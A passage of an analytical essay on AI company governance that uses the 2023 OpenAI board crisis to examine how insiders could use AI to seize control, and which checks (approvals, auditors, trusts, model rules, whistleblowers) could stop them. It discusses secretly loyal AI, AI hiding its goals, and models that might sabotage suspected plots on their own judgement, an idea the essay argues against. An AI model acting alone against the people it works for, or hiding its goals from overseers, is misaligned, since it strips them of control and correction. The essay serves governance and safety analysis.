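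In the basic model, a rule like this makes mistaken dismissals very rare. If the four had judged independently, and removing Altman would have been a mistake worth −1, all four would have favoured it only 0.06 per cent of the time. But the rule would also have blocked a good dismissal worth +1 about half the time.

But their judgements were far from independent. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from one person, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. It hadn't occurred to him to check her accounts with the other people they concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. The three outside directors had their own experience of Altman, so they didn't depend entirely on the memo, but to the extent that they relied on it, four votes gave little more protection than one.

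WilmerHale also found that the board acted hastily, without warning important people, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. This fits poorly with the board's announcement, which described the process as "deliberative". Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors kept their plan secret because they thought Altman would use any warning to stop them, but secrecy also left the plan untested. In *OpenAI #12*, commenting on a Wall Street Journal investigation, thezvi writes that the directors were counting on Murati's support but didn't tell even her why they had dismissed Altman, largely to protect her as a source. She then turned against them. WilmerHale found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. An insider who plans in secret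 will have the same difficulty predicting how colleagues will react.

None of this proves that the directors were wrong about Altman. thezvi thinks the evidence justified removing him but that the board carried it out badly. After seeing WilmerHale's findings, the new board unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right people to lead OpenAI. The episode is also a poor test of the unilateralist's curse. WilmerHale concluded that the cause was a loss of trust, not a disagreement about safety or the pace of development, so the directors were not mainly estimating what would be best for humanity.

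That question did come up once the crisis had begun. By Sutskever's account, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. He also testified that within days of the dismissal, the handful of people on the board discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, another of the world's leading AI companies. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

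### What staff can stop

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could make using it too damaging. The employees were protecting a chief executive from the body that was supposed to oversee him. Their power is often cited as a hopeful sign, because a chief executive who tried to seize control would need the same employees, but it restrains only people the staff oppose. A popular leader with a dangerous plan might have their support, especially if they didn't know about the plan.

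Staff would have less power if AI systems could do most of their work. OpenAI was worth little without its researchers in 2023, so their threat to leave was close to a threat to end the company. If AI did the research, a walkout would do much less damage. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without fearing one, which would make its formal power more effective. However, a chief executive whose orders the AI systems followed could ignore both the board and the staff. The outcome would depend on who controlled the systems at the time of the dispute, and a board resolution would not by itself transfer that control.

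Even in 2023 the board depended on Altman's management for much of what it knew. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). A board in that position will probably hear of a plan only after somebody has carried it out, too late to stop it. thezvi argues that Altman's assurance that the board can fire him means little because the failed dismissal left him in effective control. Nobody has tested the board's power to fire him since then.

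### The founders' fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders had worried about one person having control long before this. In 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, which Musk wanted to lead. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of their emails in response to Musk's lawsuit, so one side of the dispute chose what to include, but the most important message appears in full.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that September, objecting that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. Musk had told them he didn't want such control. They replied that he might keep it anyway, since he had shown during the negotiations how much control mattered to him. Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, could create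 an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

In their argument, Musk's present sincerity is weak evidence of what he would do later with far more power, so the argument doesn't require him to be a bad person or to have lied about his intentions. The same doubt applies to any insider who promises a temporary takeover. The two men also asked whether AGI was really Altman's main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from raising the issue of control sooner. Musk ended the talks within minutes of their message. He could have answered that his plan already dealt with the problem, since he had earlier proposed that his initial control would soon give way to a larger board.

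At the 2026 trial, Altman similarly testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. The court dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it wasn't deciding which founders deserved to be trusted with such power.

### How likely a takeover by a chief executive is

Few people have estimated this risk. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of a forecasting group guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is 2 to 20 per cent, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. Their estimate would be higher if it included takeovers by small groups. The range includes nonplus's figure of about 8 per cent for routes that involve a company leader alone, though that figure assumes somewhat different conditions.

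These guesses are opinions, and the highest is ten times the lowest. They also cover every motive. The essay's scenario assumes a chief executive who is power-hungry but also wants the best for humanity, and it leaves readers to judge how plausible he is. The guesses therefore don't show how often a sincere insider would try to take over, or how often one would be mistaken about the benefits.

AI Futures Project argues that an AI loyal to a chief executive would look basically the same from the outside as one using him until it can turn on him. Someone planning a takeover would therefore have to be extremely confident about the goals of a system they couldn't inspect. Even an insider who is right about their own good intentions could hand control to an AI that doesn't share them. In the unilateralist's curse model, this adds another large error to the insider's estimate of the takeover's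 value.

### Requiring a second person's approval

A company can prevent its most optimistic member from acting alone by requiring several people to agree. Forethought recommends that AI companies make their security strong enough to withstand their own senior executives, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. AI Futures Project suggests giving chief executives access only to what their work requires, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and ensuring that no single human or AI understands the whole monitoring system.

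A second signature gives much less protection when the leader can choose who signs. Suppose the leader and each colleague independently have a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful step worth −1. If the company assigns the second person at random, both will favour the step 2.5 per cent of the time. If the leader can instead ask up to ten colleagues in turn until one agrees, the chance of getting two signatures is 13 per cent, almost as high as the chance of getting one. The real figure could be higher, because colleagues who owe their jobs to the leader don't judge independently. The rule therefore works best when the leader can neither choose the second person nor dismiss them for refusing.

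Forethought acknowledges a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons for building them anyway. No leader alone can remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. Other safeguards are harder to abolish if they cause little inconvenience and most people accept the reasons for them. Leaders may also think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards that prevent the opportunity might keep them from considering it.

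That last reason is especially relevant to sincere insiders. Someone like Sutskever, who said he made no plan to remove Altman while it was infeasible, may never have to resist the temptation to seize control if circumstances make it infeasible. Forethought also argues that today's leaders have a selfish reason to agree to such limits, because none of them knows who will be ahead when the technology arrives. This argument weakens as one company pulls ahead, which is a reason to adopt the limits early.

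Sharing access can work against this aim if it gives more people the power to act alone. If a company gave ten executives, rather than one, unrestricted use of a system capable of supporting a coup, any of the ten could attempt one alone. The company would do better to share the ability to inspect the system, approve its use or defend against it. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. This strengthened possible targets without giving everyone the same means of attack, but Anthropic alone decided who would receive the model.

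### Outside auditors

People outside the company can also look for signs of a plot. In December 2026 the White House announced that the six signatories of its AI accord would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January deadlines for control standards and reviews by the companies' boards.

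The companies could abandon these promises. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company that hires its own auditor can usually choose a different one next time. Laws would be harder to escape, but companies have some influence over those too. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complaining that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in several states. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy on reporting serious incidents.

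Even a permanent, independent auditor can only provide information, and somebody else has to act on it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors found that having the power to act was not enough. An auditor could still have helped them by telling them if they were mistaken, or by giving them an independent account of the company's affairs. With that account, they would have depended less on one executive's screenshots and could have shown the staff evidence without exposing her.

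An auditor who checks a system only before its public release may miss what a company does with it internally. AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to begin with early transparency about what happens inside the companies. By the time AI systems can hide their goals and pass them on to their successors, it wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee. It thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent insiders from making AI secretly loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own. Such oversight would give the government a great deal of information about the most powerful technology in the country. Both groups of researchers warn that a head of state could also seize power, so an auditor who answers only to the president would protect against a takeover by company insiders but could make one by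 the president more likely.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to build a check into its ownership through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board and whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it gave its seven founders, who had all left OpenAI, a single special share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that this share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Public investors therefore have almost no say in how the company is run.

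This protects the company from shareholders who would sacrifice safety for faster profits. It offers less protection from the founders, because if all seven vote together, the other shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. The founders also left the same company and built another one together, so they probably share many assumptions about AI, which makes their judgements less independent. If they disagree among themselves, the arrangement is safer than giving the same share to one person.

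The trust is the main counterweight because the directors it elects could in principle replace the chief executive, but small details can weaken it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published under a pseudonym, describes the board shortly before the public offering. The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, who could break ties. Until the trust filled its empty seat, its directors could not outvote those chosen by shareholders.

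The founders' special vote and the trust's power can both end. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. loops found no provision in the company's pre-offering charter letting other shareholders overrule the trust, and inferred that any way of dissolving it must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people would have to agree to remove the company's most important check.

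A trust that elects directors works slowly. It can replace a leader who becomes reckless over months, but it has no part in daily decisions about who may use an unreleased model and for what. An insider who misused such a model might finish before the trustees could meet.

### Rules for the AI systems

AI systems themselves could be a different kind of check. Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Forethought wants these to include rules against helping with coups. It also proposes that models used for AI research refuse to help anyone evade security or build secret loyalties into AI systems. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids it to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past rulers needed. OpenAI's Model Spec has broader language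 against using its models to undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life.

If the models follow these rules reliably, an insider can't use them in place of human accomplices. But the company writes the rules and trains the models, so it can change both. It may also keep versions that never refuse a request, for research or testing. AI Futures Project recommends that every sufficiently powerful AI be required to follow the published rules, including AIs that only the company's staff can use. Without that requirement, the company could exempt the AIs used by the people best placed to carry out a coup.

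Some writers would like the AI to do more than refuse. A model that discovered a plot could alert the authorities or sabotage the plan, but it would then be acting alone on its own judgement. Copies of one model take part in an enormous number of conversations. If they wrongly detected a plot in one conversation in a million, a billion conversations would produce about a thousand false alarms. People could also forge evidence of a plot to provoke the model into doing damage.

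Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action of its own, and OpenAI has told its models in the Model Spec not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. These instructions are a sensible response to the curse, because a refusal usually leaves humans free to reconsider, while an intervention may not. A refusal can still do harm if, for example, an AI mistakes a lawful military or police operation for a coup and blocks it. If every copy made the same mistake, the government could not turn to another one. Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, which would reduce both this danger and the danger of secret loyalties.

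### The cost of too many vetoes

Each of these checks gives somebody the power to say no. Enough of them would turn the company into a spoiler case.

In 2017, Musk proposed that OpenAI's board have about twelve directors, or perhaps sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world, and that nobody could join or leave unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. This rule would have stopped any faction from quickly packing the board with allies, but it would also have made directors hard to remove. Suppose that removing a particular director has a value of +1 and that the others judge this independently. On a board of twelve, that director would presumably vote to stay, so all eleven others would have to agree, which would happen only 15 per cent of the time. On a board of sixteen, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Musk also wanted the right to appoint four directors, who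 could have protected one another indefinitely. A rule intended to stop one person from taking control can therefore protect someone who already has it.

A company can avoid much of this by using different rules for different decisions. Requiring four people out of five to agree would suit giving one executive unrestricted access to a new model, because a mistaken approval might be irreversible, while a mistaken refusal would only cause some delay. Two votes out of five would be better for pausing a system that seems to be out of control. The company would then rarely miss a necessary pause. It would pause unnecessarily more often, but it could restart the system afterwards.

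Competition makes caution harder to maintain. If one company requires five approvals for every experiment and its rivals require one, the rivals may get ahead, and the company with the fewest checks will have the most powerful AI. The curse would then operate among companies instead of among the people within one company. Rules that apply to every leading company avoid this problem, which is a practical argument for putting at least some of these checks into law.

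Vetoes are also easier to defend when they cover few decisions. Employees who need several signatures to fix an ordinary fault will soon look for ways around the system, and managers will be tempted to abolish it. The decisions that affect whether someone could seize control are much rarer: who may use a model without safeguards, who may change its loyalties or switch off its monitoring, and who may deploy it in an army.

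### Whether exposing a plot is also acting alone

If all these checks failed, the last one would be an employee who noticed something wrong and told somebody. The unilateralist's curse applies to whistleblowers too, even well-meaning ones. Anyone who knows about a suspicious project can expose it without colleagues' agreement, so the employee most inclined to suspect a plot decides for everyone. If twenty people work on a harmless secret project and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a plot, the chance that at least one raises the alarm is 88 per cent.

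A false report to a competent investigator wastes time and may damage reputations, but the investigator can find out that it was false. Failing to report a real plot could have irreversible consequences. If missing a plot would be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, an employee should report anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a real plot.

The employee should still consider why colleagues have kept quiet. Suppose that the employee's own evidence suggests a 50 per cent chance of a plot, and that nine colleagues have seen similar evidence. Each would have reported it 30 per cent of the time if the plot were real and 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. Their silence lowers the odds to

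(0.70 / 0.95)^9 = 0.064,

or a probability of about 6 per cent. The correction is large, and an employee who ignored it would be badly overconfident. But 6 per cent is still well above the 1 per cent needed to justify a report. These figures are invented, and a different ratio of costs could reverse the answer.

Colleagues' silence may also have little to do with what they believe. thezvi writes that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed, and had threatened to take away their equity. People under such pressure may keep quiet whatever they have seen. Companies that want honest reports and employees who want to interpret one another's silence correctly have a reason to get rid of these agreements.

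It also matters whom the employee tells. After WilmerHale's review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline is useful against misconduct by a manager, but less so against a chief executive who can find out what callers have reported or shut the line down. Sutskever reasonably took his concerns to directors with the legal power to act on them, but much of the trouble came afterwards, when the directors acted without investigating further. A regulator or legislature would be harder for the company's leaders to control, though perhaps slower to understand the evidence.

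An employee can also warn the public without revealing secrets. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but thought the company was trying its best. Readers could weigh both opinions, and neither man had made the decision for anyone else.

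A whistleblower who reveals a plot is in much the same position as Ellsberg, but one who published the model, or instructions for misusing it, would let more people act alone. An employee with evidence of a plot rarely needs to publish either, because an investigator can examine the logs and question the people involved without giving the technology to anyone new.
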